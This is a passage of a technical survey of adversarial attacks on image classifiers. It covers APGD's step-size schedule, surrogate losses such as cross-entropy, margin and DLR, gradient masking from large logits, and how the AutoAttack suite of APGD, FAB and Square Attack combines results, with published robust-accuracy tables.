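APGD was the strongest attack on all four, even though picking the best of three step sizes after seeing the results favours PGD. Its lead over momentum PGD was between 0.13 and 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and between 0.66 and 0.89 on MNIST. A badly chosen step size weakens plain PGD by much more than these margins. On the Mądry model for CIFAR-10, plain PGD with a step size of 2ε left robust accuracy at 46.46%, which is 1.63 points higher than with ε/4 and so a weaker attack. Adding momentum alone removed most of this gap, lowering robust accuracy to 44.99% at the same step size.

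On these models, APGD mainly protects against a poorly chosen step size and improves only slightly on a good one. Four classifiers from 2019 or earlier are a narrow basis for a general rule, and in Croce and Hein's wider comparison on 43 models, a fixed step of 2ε did better on some.

### When a higher loss is not progress

The direction of each PGD step and the schedule of APGD both depend on the assumption that a rising loss brings the image closer to misclassification. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. It compares two altered versions of one ten-class, CIFAR-sized problem, both within a budget of 8/255.

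| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Label | correct | wrong |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the predicted label depends on whether another class has a higher probability. In the first version, the probability lost by the correct class is spread over the nine other classes, and none of them becomes more probable than the correct class. In the second, most of the lost probability goes to a single class.

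With ten classes, a loss above 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10) guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have a higher one. If the loss is below 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), the classification must be correct, because the correct class has more than half the probability. Between these values, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the classification is correct, and both of these points are in that range.

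Liu and colleagues also mapped the surroundings of six images. Around three of them, the correct class was least probable in the same area where its margin over the strongest rival was smallest. Around the other three, these were two separate areas, and an attack that follows cross-entropy would head for the wrong one. The six images are illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

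This problem affects APGD more than plain PGD in one respect. PGD uses the loss only for its gradient, but APGD also compares loss values to decide where to resume. Suppose it has passed a point where the correct class has a probability of 40% and one rival has 39%. That image is almost misclassified, but its loss is only 0.92. If the attack has also visited the first version in the table, with a loss of 1.196 and a gap of ten percentage points, it will return to that one and search there with a shorter step. The natural remedy is a loss that compares the correct class with its rivals, and APGD's schedule works with any loss.

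### The algorithm as code

Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, includes a version of APGD that cites Croce and Hein's paper and repository. As in the paper, it uses a momentum of 0.75, starts with a step of 2ε and returns to the best point. It keeps a separate step size for each image in a batch. It differs from the paper in several small ways.

Torchattacks departs most usefully from the pseudocode in what it counts as success. The pseudocode returns the point with the highest loss, while Torchattacks stores any point that the classifier mislabels along the way, whatever its loss, and reports the image as broken. The library's rule is better for measuring robustness, because an attack that visited both versions in the last table and tested only the one with the higher loss would report a failure.

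The library's test for Condition 1 is slightly stricter than the paper's. It halves the step size when the loss rose in 75% or less of the iterations in an interval, while the paper requires less than 75%. In a run of 100 iterations, this difference can matter only at iteration 57, which ends the only interval (16 iterations) where 75% is a whole number of iterations. The code also compares the loss after the first step with a placeholder of zero instead of the loss at the starting point. Cross-entropy is practically always above zero, so the first step nearly always counts as a rise. Condition 2 cannot hold at the first checkpoint, because the code starts as if it had just halved the step size.

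The differences are larger with short budgets. Torchattacks rounds the intervals between checkpoints down to whole numbers, with a minimum of one. At 100 iterations this reproduces the paper's checkpoints, although each check comes one gradient step earlier than in the pseudocode, so the final step can be ε/128. At the library's default of ten iterations, the paper's formula gives checkpoints at 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, while the library checks after the second step and every step from then on, which nearly eliminates the long exploration phase. One step that fails to raise the loss is then enough to halve the step size and return the attack to its best point, and the tenth step can already be as short as ε/128. An evaluator who reports "APGD" with the default settings has run a different search from the one Croce and Hein tested, and should state the number of iterations.

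### Later work on the schedule

The constants 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 were not derived, and most later attacks have kept them. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) introduced Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), which combines successive gradients differently from APGD to choose its direction but keeps APGD's starting step and both halving conditions. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) ran both attacks on 30 defended models for 100 iterations. With a loss that measures the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival, ACG reduced accuracy more than APGD did on 27 of the models, by at most 0.70 points. Changing how an attack chooses its direction can therefore strengthen it without any change to the step-size rule.

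Yamamura and colleagues also tuned the constants with an automatic search on five CIFAR-10 models, which led them to 0.43, 0.24 and 0.08. For 100 iterations, these values put the checkpoints at 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94, so the attack keeps its longest step for nearly twice as long as before and can halve it only six times. They then tried the new constants in ACG on nine other models, using two losses. Robust accuracy fell in 14 of the 18 cases, by at most 0.22 points, and rose in the other four, by at most 0.26. The original values were apparently not the best possible, but changing them made little difference at this budget. With these results, they did not report the same test for APGD itself.

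The best constants may also change with the budget. ReACG, an attack by Yamamura and colleagues, combines the new checkpoints with a rescaled search direction. On CIFAR models, it was typically stronger than ACG up to about 200 iterations and weaker from 400 onwards. On ImageNet, it was stronger at every budget up to 1,000. Since ReACG changes both the direction and the schedule, either could explain the reversal on CIFAR.

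Other methods set the step size differently. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a step that shrinks from 2ε to 0 along a cosine curve. This also moves from broad to local search, but it ignores the loss, so the step shrinks on schedule even if the loss is misleading or still rising. APGD uses one step size for all the pixels of an image, whereas *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* replaces the sign with a separate scaling for each pixel, computed from accumulated gradients. That method is designed to produce adversarial examples that transfer between networks, so its success there is weak evidence about attacks on a model whose gradients the evaluator can compute.

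In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity presented a stronger variant of APGD in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. The variant changes the loss and the way the attack starts but keeps the rest of APGD, including Croce and Hein's schedule.

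## The loss that an attack maximises

An attacker wants a wrong label, but a gradient method can't optimise the label directly. The label stays the same under almost every tiny change to the image, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The attacker therefore maximises a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that should rise as the image approaches an error. A bad choice of loss can weaken an attack far more than a bad step size. Croce and Hein ran plain PGD on the cross-entropy loss with three very different step sizes against a CIFAR-10 model that Pang and colleagues published in 2020, and robust accuracy stayed between 85.67% and 85.73%. With a step of ε/4 and either of the other two common losses, it fell below 1%.

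### Three losses

Write zᵢ for the logit of class i and y for the correct class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), where K is the number of classes. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

∇CE = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

A step along this gradient lowers the correct logit and raises the wrong ones, each in proportion to its probability.

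The margin loss compares the correct class only with its strongest rival:

CW = −z_y + max zᵢ, over the wrong classes i

The initials stand for Carlini and Wagner, who used this margin in a different kind of attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, 2020) writes their attack as minimising the squared size of the change plus c · max(z_y − max zᵢ, 0), with a binary search for the constant c. The cut-off at zero removes the second term once the label is wrong. PGD needs neither the distance term nor the cut-off, because its projection already limits the change.

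Apart from ties, the margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier errs. It therefore ranks the previous section's two altered images correctly, with a loss of 0.50 for the misclassified one and −0.40 for the correctly classified one, whereas cross-entropy ranked them in the wrong order.

Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by another gap between logits. If z₍₁₎ is the highest logit, z₍₂₎ the second highest and so on, then

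DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR. Multiplying every logit by a positive constant changes cross-entropy and the margin loss, but not DLR or the predicted label.

Targeted versions aim at one chosen wrong class t. For cross-entropy, the attacker maximises log p_t, and for the margin loss, −z_y + z_t. The targeted DLR loss also has a different denominator:

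DLR_t = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

### Large logits and vanishing gradients

Suppose a three-class network gives logits of 30 for the correct class and 10 and 0 for the others. The exact probability of the correct class, p_y, is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹. Single precision, the usual number format for these computations, has no value between 1 and roughly 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the computer rounds p_y to 1. The factor 1 − p_y in the gradient then becomes zero, which removes the term that would lower the correct logit.

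The rival's term stays nonzero because the format can store a number as small as 2 × 10⁻⁹ when nothing large is added to it. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so it can still take a full step, but that step is aimed only at raising the wrong logits. If the network's logits are ten times larger, the rival's probability is too small to store and the whole gradient is exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD does not move from its starting point.

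| Logits | Cross-entropy gradient with respect to each logit, in single precision | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | −0.156, 0.114, 0.042 | −2 | −0.67 |
| 30, 10, 0 | 0, 2 × 10⁻⁹, 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −20 | −0.67 |
| 300, 100, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −200 | −0.67 |

If the logits of the three networks in the table always differed by these constant factors, the networks would agree on the label of every image and be equally robust. The last one would look safer only under an attack that maximises cross-entropy, because of a simple form of gradient masking.

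Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and each time ran 100 iterations of PGD on cross-entropy, with a budget of 0.031, on 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

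In their runs on the full test set, the same model had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. With cross-entropy as the loss, plain PGD with three step sizes, momentum PGD with the same three, and APGD all left exactly 78.94% of the images correctly classified, because the gradient was missing. The small drop from clean accuracy probably came from the five random starting points, since the choice of attack made no difference.

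The results for AutoAttack's components show how much the choice of loss can matter. On the Atzmon model, robust accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. On the Pang model, it was 89.48% and 0.00%, respectively. These comparisons change more than the loss, however, because the cross-entropy attack ran once and the targeted attack ran against nine classes. The next table varies only the loss, using plain PGD with a step of ε/4, 100 iterations and five starts throughout.

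| Model | Clean accuracy | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 78.94% | 40.28% | 51.99% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 85.73% | 0.54% | 0.47% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.10% | 65.86% | 49.01% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.83% | 45.82% | 46.30% |

The loss accounts for nearly the whole effect on the Pang model. On the Atzmon model, the margin loss beat DLR by almost 12 points, even though the margin loss depends on the scale of the logits. It could do so because a constant factor multiplies every entry of its gradient equally and doesn't change their signs. Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could still mask the margin loss, but for an attack that uses only the gradient's signs, this would require numbers too large or too small for the number format to represent.

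Cross-entropy was the strongest of the three losses on the Mądry model. Croce and Hein kept it for one of AutoAttack's components, partly because it gave the best results on randomised defences. A randomised model can give the same image a different label on each run, so an image that barely crosses the decision boundary may not be misclassified every time. Maximising cross-entropy lowers the model's confidence in the correct class.

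### What the DLR denominator changes

The denominator of DLR varies from one altered image to the next, so it affects the direction of the attack as well as the size of the gradient. For a correctly classified image, the quotient rule gives

∇DLR = [−(z₍₂₎ − z₍₃₎)∇z_y + (z_y − z₍₃₎)∇z₍₂₎ − (z_y − z₍₂₎)∇z₍₃₎] / (z_y − z₍₃₎)²

With logits of 30, 10 and 0, the weights in the brackets are −10 for the correct class, 30 for the rival and −20 for the third class. The attack therefore pushes the third logit down twice as hard as the correct one. Lowering the third logit from 0 to −20 would raise the loss from −0.67 to −0.40, but the correct class's logit would still be 20 above its rival's.

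Croce and Hein wanted the DLR loss to favour points where the top two logits are close together and the third is well below. The weight on the third logit shrinks to zero as the top two approach each other, so it diverts the attack most when the input is far from being misclassified, which is where many attacks begin. That may be part of the reason DLR lagged behind the margin loss on the Atzmon model. A larger step size helped there, and plain PGD on DLR with a step of 2ε left 44.62% accuracy.

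DLR was still a safer choice than the margin loss for APGD. Over 43 models, average robust accuracy under APGD was 48.53% with DLR, 49.46% with the margin loss and 54.00% with cross-entropy. When Croce and Hein compared the losses model by model across all their versions of PGD and APGD, the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and at most 5 points stronger.

### Logits close to zero

Very small logits can also make an attack less effective. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, examined 19 defended CIFAR-10 models and found two whose logits were all close to zero. Neither model gave any class a probability above 0.51 on any image, while the highest probability in each of the other 17 was close to 1.

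They suggest that cross-entropy attacks struggle with such models because the loss hardly changes between iterations. But the size of the gradient doesn't matter for a signed attack. A likelier reason, based on the gradient formula, is that if ten classes all have a probability near 0.1, the attack gives every wrong class about the same weight, so much of it goes into raising logits that have little chance of overtaking the correct one.

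For one of the two models, by Jin and Rinard, APGD on cross-entropy left 52.34% of the images correctly classified. Schwinn and colleagues then divided each image's logits by their largest absolute value and multiplied them by a constant before computing the probabilities. This change alone lowered the figure to 18.29%. But small logits can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't change the sign of the margin loss's gradient, and that loss still left 47.78%, while DLR left 21.33%. Both of the more effective losses divide by a quantity that depends on the image, which changes the direction of the attack. It remains unclear why that helps so much on this model.

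Their own loss, Jitter, keeps the rescaling. It measures the distance between the resulting probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), and adds random noise so that the attack tries different directions. It reduced the Jin and Rinard model's robust accuracy to 7.54%. With APGD as the attack, Jitter gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 19 models, although it beat the next-best loss by one point or less on 16 of them. Among the three older losses, the margin loss was strongest on 12 models, cross-entropy on four and DLR on three, so an evaluator who chose any one of them in advance would often have missed the strongest.

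### Targets, and problems with few classes

Untargeted attacks tend to produce the same few wrong classes. Averaged over the 19 models, the untargeted DLR attack that Schwinn and colleagues studied caused about 243 of every 1,000 cat images to be classified as dogs and only 8 as cars. Maximising the margin or DLR loss pushes an image towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, even if another class would be easier to reach within the budget. A targeted attack tries the other classes as well, which takes one run per class.

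Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs of APGD on the DLR loss with five untargeted runs. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12.48 points. On MNIST, it did so for only two of nine models. Part of the targeted attack's advantage on the first three datasets may come from its four additional runs.

Untargeted DLR needs at least three classes because its formula contains the third-highest logit. Substituting the second-highest in a two-class problem would not work, because the numerator and denominator would be equal for every correctly classified image and the loss would stay at −1. For these images, a targeted loss with the untargeted denominator would also equal −1 whenever the target ranked third. Croce and Hein avoided this by averaging the third- and fourth-highest logits in the targeted denominator, so targeted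 DLR needs at least four classes.

Public code has not always made this limit clear. The AutoAttack code sorts the logits and looks up the ones it needs by position. Users whose models have too few classes have seen it stop with an out-of-range index error that doesn't mention the number of classes. Torchattacks sets the number of targets to one less than the number of classes, which prevents the attack from targeting more wrong classes than there are but doesn't help when the model has fewer than four logits.

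Dropping the DLR attack from AutoAttack would leave APGD with only cross-entropy and its rounding problem. With two classes, the margin loss is a natural replacement for DLR. If m is the margin loss, cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(m)), which always rises with m, so the two losses give the same signed steps in exact arithmetic. In floating point, the margin loss still works at logit sizes where cross-entropy rounds to zero.

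### Imbalanced gradients

The gradient of the margin loss has two parts, −∇z_y and ∇z_j, where y is the true class and j is the wrong class with the highest logit. If one part is much larger than the other, it alone determines the sign of nearly every entry of the gradient. Ma and colleagues call this an imbalanced gradient. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* summarises their argument that the problem can affect any loss built from several logits, including cross-entropy and DLR, and can lead the attack to a poor solution. The earlier example with logits of 30, 10 and 0 was an extreme case, in which rounding removed one part of the cross-entropy gradient altogether.

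The larger part does give the fastest increase in the loss at the current point, but that increase may soon stop. In a made-up example, an attacker can change a single pixel by an amount d between −8 and 8. The correct class's logit is 10 − 2d while d is between −0.25 and 0.25, and it stays at 10.5 below that range and 9.5 above it. The rival class's logit is 5 − 0.75d everywhere. The classifier errs only when d is below about −7.3.

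At d = 0, raising d lowers the correct logit at a rate of 2, while lowering d raises the rival logit at a rate of only 0.75. An attack that maximises the margin loss therefore increases d, which moves it away from the error.

| What PGD follows, with a step of 2 | Successive values of d | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loss throughout | 2, 0, 2, 0, … | never succeeds |
| Correct logit first, then margin loss | 2, 2, 2, … then 0, 2, 0, … | never succeeds |
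| Rival's logit first, then margin loss | −2, −4, −6, −8 | succeeds at step 4 |

The last two rows are a small version of the margin decomposition attack that Ma and colleagues proposed. It follows one part of the margin loss for the first half of the iterations and the full loss for the second half. On the next restart, it begins with the other part. The attacker doesn't have to know in advance which part is dominant. (In this example, plain PGD with a step of 16 would also succeed, by jumping to 8 and then to −8.)

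*Alternating Objectives* tests margin decomposition on 15 defended CIFAR-10 models, with 100 iterations and one run. Margin decomposition reduced every model's robust accuracy further than plain PGD on the margin loss did, by between 0.58 and 2.25 points. The attacks differed in step size as well as loss, since margin decomposition shrinks its step from 2ε to 0 and plain PGD used a fixed ε/4. Five runs, which use each part of the loss in turn, lowered robust accuracy by at most another 0.21 points. The models were not chosen for having imbalanced gradients, so the gain could be much larger on a model whose gradients are severely imbalanced.

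### Changing the loss during a run

Margin decomposition switches between parts of one loss, but an attack can also switch between whole losses. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* proposes dividing a PGD run into equal stages with different losses, where each later stage starts from the point the previous one reached. The experiments used 25 defended models, 100 iterations with a fixed step of ε/4, and no random start. Cross-entropy followed by the margin loss was stronger than either loss alone on all 25 models. Compared with the stronger single loss, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 2.08 on ImageNet.

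Most of that gain comes from using two losses. In one comparison on the 15 CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy and the margin loss were each run separately for 50 iterations, and the results were combined image by image. The published figures average to a drop in robust accuracy of 0.77 points compared with the better single loss run for 100 iterations. Starting the second run from where the first ended added the remaining 0.28 points. On every model, adding the losses together in fixed proportions worked less well than alternating them.

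Combining losses helps only if they differ enough. Switching from the margin loss to DLR gave results within 0.06 points of the margin loss alone. The order also mattered, and cross-entropy worked better as the first loss on all 15 CIFAR-10 models. A plausible reason is that cross-entropy first raises the scores of several wrong classes at once, and the margin loss can then focus on the one whose score is closest to the correct class's.

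With all three losses in turn, this simple PGD beat AutoAttack's white-box components on the same 15 models by an average of 0.42 points, measured against the strongest component on each. But those were single untargeted runs, and AutoAttack itself uses nine targets for two of the three. Croce and Hein's results for the targeted DLR attack cover five of the same models:

| Model | PGD with three losses | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
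|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | 50.27% | 49.32% | 49.25% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.97% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 55.35% | 54.94% | 54.92% |
| Zhang, D. and colleagues | 45.32% | 44.85% | 44.83% |
| Zhang, H. and colleagues (TRADES) | 53.41% | 53.10% | 53.08% |

The targeted attack was stronger on all five, but it used nine runs to the alternating attack's one. Alternation therefore improves a low-compute attack but does not replace targeting.

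Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried to close that gap by adding a similar switch to APGD. Their simplest variant uses cross-entropy in the short initialisation phase, which computes the first gradient, and untargeted DLR in the main loop. It beat ordinary untargeted APGD with DLR on all 12 models tested, by 0.18 to 1.10 points, with almost no change in running time. The reverse order was weaker on all eight models where they tried it. Starting with cross-entropy had also worked best for plain PGD.

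It is surprising that such a brief use of cross-entropy matters this much. One possible cause is APGD's record of the highest loss. Cross-entropy is always positive, but DLR is at most zero while the point is correctly classified. If the record keeps its initial cross-entropy value, no correctly classified point can exceed it, and the attack returns to its starting point each time it halves the step size. Al-Najjar and Jelasity don't say whether they reset the record, so the benefit could come partly from these accidental restarts.

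A second variant adds a few early steps that push the image away from the tenth most likely class. Its robust accuracy figures were within 0.70 points of targeted APGD's on every model and within 0.20 on all but one. On a CIFAR-10 model, it took 275 seconds, compared with 1,938 for the targeted attack. The targeted attack still gave the lower robust accuracy on all 12 models. Combining the two attacks image by image lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.12 points compared with the targeted attack alone, so an evaluator who already runs targeted APGD would gain little from the new variant except speed.

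## AutoAttack: four attacks and one combined score

AutoAttack runs four attacks on a model and reports one figure for robust accuracy. The first two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy loss and the other using the targeted DLR loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image across a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, recolours random squares of the image without computing a gradient. Croce and Hein wanted attacks with different weaknesses because they had seen each kind fail badly on some model while another kind worked.

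### FAB: the smallest change that crosses a boundary

FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image. Unlike PGD, which tries to raise a loss while keeping the change within the budget ε, FAB doesn't use a loss as its objective and can exceed the budget during its search. The evaluator then checks whether the change FAB found is at most ε, so one run gives a result for every budget. If FAB breaks an image with a change of 6 on the 0–255 scale, the image counts as broken at ε = 8 but not at ε = 4.

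At each iteration, FAB uses gradients at the current point to approximate the gap between the correct class's logit and another class's logit, z_y − zᵢ, by a linear function. The points where this function equals zero form a flat surface, or hyperplane, which serves as an estimate of the decision boundary between the two classes. Under the l∞ norm, its distance from the current point is

distance to class i ≈ |z_y − zᵢ| / (sum of the absolute entries of ∇z_y − ∇zᵢ)

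because moving every pixel by d in the best direction closes the gap by d times that sum. Suppose the correct class is "cat", and it leads "dog" by 6 and "car" by 8. If the sums are 0.5 for "dog" and 1 for "car", the estimated distances are 12 and 8. FAB heads for the "car" boundary, whereas an attack on the margin loss would push towards "dog", the rival with the higher logit.

DeepFool, an older attack, moves straight to the nearest estimated boundary, a hyperplane. This is fast but often ends farther from the original image than necessary. As *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* explains, FAB finds two points on the hyperplane, the one closest to the current point and the one closest to the original image, and moves to a weighted average of them. The second point gets a weight of D/(D + D₀), up to a fixed maximum, where D is the distance from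 the current point to the hyperplane and D₀ is the distance from the original image to the hyperplane. Near the boundary this weight is small, so the attack stays close to the current point, where the linear approximation is most accurate. FAB also overshoots the hyperplane slightly, which helps it cross the real boundary sooner.

Whenever FAB reaches a misclassified point, it records the point if it is the closest so far, moves 10% of the way back towards the original image and continues from there. If the largest pixel change was 10, the search resumes from a point where it is 9. PGD with a budget of 8 could not visit either point, but FAB can follow the boundary from there back into the permitted region. At the end, FAB uses three more forward passes to search for a closer crossing on the straight line between the best point and the original.

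FAB has no step size to choose, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change its distance formula. Its designers say these two properties make it resist gradient masking. They are right about masking caused by large logits. On the model by Atzmon and colleagues, whose logits made cross-entropy fail in the previous section, FAB left 40.73% of the images correctly classified, about half as many as APGD on cross-entropy did. But FAB still takes its direction from gradients, so it can fail completely where they are uninformative about the surrounding region.

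The untargeted version of FAB needs the gradients of all classes at every iteration, which takes too much computation for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a version that targets one wrong class per run. With nine targets, this version was stronger than untargeted FAB with five restarts on 29 of the 32 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested.

### Square Attack: random search

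*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that needs only a model's class scores. The attack tries a random change to the image and measures how far the correct class's score is above the highest score among the other classes. It keeps the change only if this lead shrinks. Testing each change takes one forward pass through the network, called a query.

Square Attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, it moves each colour channel up or down by ε at random. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to this pattern. Each later proposal places a square at a random position and, separately for each colour channel, adds either 2ε or −2ε to all its pixels. After clipping, the whole square is at +ε or −ε in that channel. Like PGD with a step size of 2ε, Square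 Attack therefore visits only corners of the permitted region, except where a pixel is nearly black or white.

The squares shrink during the run, much as APGD shortens its step, but on a schedule fixed in advance. AutoAttack starts with squares that cover 80% of the image and halves the area at set points. For a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the rounding rule in the paper gives these sizes:

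| Stage of the run | Side of the square |
|---|---|
| Up to query 10 | 29 pixels |
| 10 to 50 | 20 |
| 50 to 200 | 14 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 7 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 5 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 4 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 3 |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 2 |

This schedule is meant for 10,000 queries, and Andriushchenko and colleagues rescale it for other budgets. AutoAttack stops at 5,000 queries but doesn't rescale the schedule, so on CIFAR-10 it never tries the two smallest sizes.

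The theoretical support for the attack is limited. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search on a smooth function, with no limit on the change, eventually reaches a point where the gradient is small, but one assumption of the proof does not directly hold for the square updates used under the l∞ norm. Better evidence comes from tests on ImageNet networks, where the attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its kind. The attack does not use gradients, so useless gradients do not affect it, but it does need scores that change as the image gets closer to being misclassified.

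### Running the suite

The standard version of AutoAttack uses 100 iterations for every white-box run. The last column below follows from these settings and the number of passes each attack needs per iteration.

| Attack, in order | Runs per image | Length of each run | Network passes if the attack never succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 100 iterations | 200 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9, one per target | 100 iterations | 1,800 |
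| FAB, targeted | 9, one per target | 100 iterations | about 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image. These include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

To combine the results image by image, the code keeps one flag per image and, before running any attack, marks the images that the model already mislabels. Each attack then receives only the images that the model has labeled correctly so far, as Croce and colleagues also state in their description of RobustBench. Skipping the rest saves computation without affecting the combined score.

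The running log counts each image only under the first attack that broke it, which can make later attacks look weaker than they are. In the RobustBench documentation, Croce and colleagues show a run on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a model by Carmon and colleagues. The model labels 46 of the images correctly. APGD on cross-entropy breaks 19 of these, and APGD on the untargeted DLR loss then breaks one of the remaining 27. But when Croce and Hein ran the two attacks separately on the full test set, the DLR attack was slightly stronger. It left 60.64% of the images correctly classified, compared with 61.74% for cross-entropy, though it had five starts and cross-entropy had one. A separate mode in the code computes each attack's score on all the images, and that is the score to compare with PGD's.

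According to Ecosyste.ms' *AutoAttack*, a copy of the project's documentation, Croce and Hein replaced untargeted DLR and untargeted FAB with the targeted versions in August 2020. An "AutoAttack" score published earlier that year may therefore come from a different suite.

### When the gradients fail

A CIFAR-10 model by Xiao and colleagues shows why the suite includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. The model's output is a discontinuous function of the image, so a tiny change to the image can make the scores jump in a way the gradient doesn't predict.

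| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 18.50% |

FAB broke no images. The two APGD attacks broke more images than the original evaluation, which had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but far fewer than Square Attack, which lowered the combined robust accuracy by more than ten points. The APGD attacks were still worth running because together they broke 1.94% of the test images that Square Attack had missed.

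Even so, 5,000 queries were too few. Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, which left only 8.0% of 500 test images correctly classified. This is close to the 7.40% from the run with 30 restarts described in the first section.

On CIFAR-10, Square Attack tends to be weaker than the gradient attacks when gradients work normally. On the Mądry model, for example, it left 53.10% of images correctly classified, while targeted DLR left 44.28%. If a model's gradients are useless and only Square Attack makes progress, the suite's score is therefore likely to be several points too high, and possibly many more.

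### The 2020 results

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 trained for the l∞ norm and six for the l2 norm, which limits the overall size of the change. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one model. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. The largest drop was from a reported 64.25% to zero, on an MNIST model by Taghanaki and colleagues. Some of the original results came from only part of the test set, so the smallest differences could be due to the choice of images.

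The components varied greatly in reliability. The last column gives the largest gap between each component's robust accuracy and that of the strongest component on the same model.

| Component | Models on which it beat the paper's own evaluation | Worst shortfall, as published |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
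| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

The published figure for Square Attack is too low. In the appendix, Croce and Hein list a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues that classified 88.55% of the images correctly under Square Attack and 0.01% under targeted DLR, a shortfall of nearly 89 points for Square Attack. Square Attack was still the strongest component on eight of the nine MNIST models and tied for strongest on the ninth.

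Combining results image by image adds little. In their tables, the strongest single attack came within 2.17 points of the full suite on each of the 49 models. Most of the suite's advantage comes from always including an attack that works on the model being tested, because an evaluator could not have reliably picked that attack beforehand. Targeted DLR would have been the best guess, but on the model of Xiao and colleagues, its upper bound on robust accuracy was almost 14 points higher than the suite's.

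Repeating this comparison on newer models would probably show smaller differences between reported and AutoAttack accuracy, because researchers began to run AutoAttack themselves. In the table that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the reported robust accuracy of seven CIFAR-10 models from 2020 matches the AutoAttack figure to two decimal places.

### Whether all four attacks are needed

If the suite is mainly a safeguard, an evaluator may want to know how much computation it takes. In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues added the attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They tested three models trained on adversarial examples and a sparse ResNet-18 whose defence relies on obscuring its gradients. The table gives their l∞ results with random starts and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

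| Model | Broken by APGD, cross-entropy | After adding targeted DLR | After adding FAB | After adding Square | Time for first two attacks | Time for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 286 | 322 | 322 | 322 | 556 s | 2,452 s |
| PreActResNet-18 | 388 | 414 | 414 | 414 | 140 s | 545 s |
| XCiT-L12 | 400 | 419 | 420 | 420 | 1,392 s | 6,041 s |
| Sparse ResNet-18 | 656 | 767 | 767 | 863 | 197 s | 693 s |

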